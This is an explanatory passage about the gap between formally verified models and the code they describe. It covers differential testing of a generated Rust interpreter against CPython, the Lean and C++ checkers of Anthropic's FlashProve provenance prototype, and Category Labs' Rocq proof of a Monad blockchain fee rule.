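Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code into the model mechanically, using fixed rules, so that repairing one rule corrects every translation that used it. Differential testing of the model against the program takes less work. Anthropic did this for a Rust interpreter it generated for part of the Python language. The interpreter has been proved to follow a formal account of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. OpenNET reports that this interpreter and CPython agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs. The remaining 850 or so disagreements turned out to be known edge cases.

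Anthropic's FlashProve, a prototype that produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model generated a particular reply, has the same kind of gap. It has two programs for checking this evidence, a slow one in Lean with a soundness proof and a fast one in C++ for everyday use. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the two programs agreed on every test, but Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Users of the C++ program are therefore relying on tests.

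A second proof can extend a result about a model to the code itself. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how developers checked a rule for the Monad blockchain that is meant to ensure accounts can pay their fees. They found the first bug in a Rocq model, working from a design document before anyone had written the program. They later proved that the C++ function behaves the same way as the model, so their original proof now applies to the function's source code. Running the function still requires trust in a C++ compiler.
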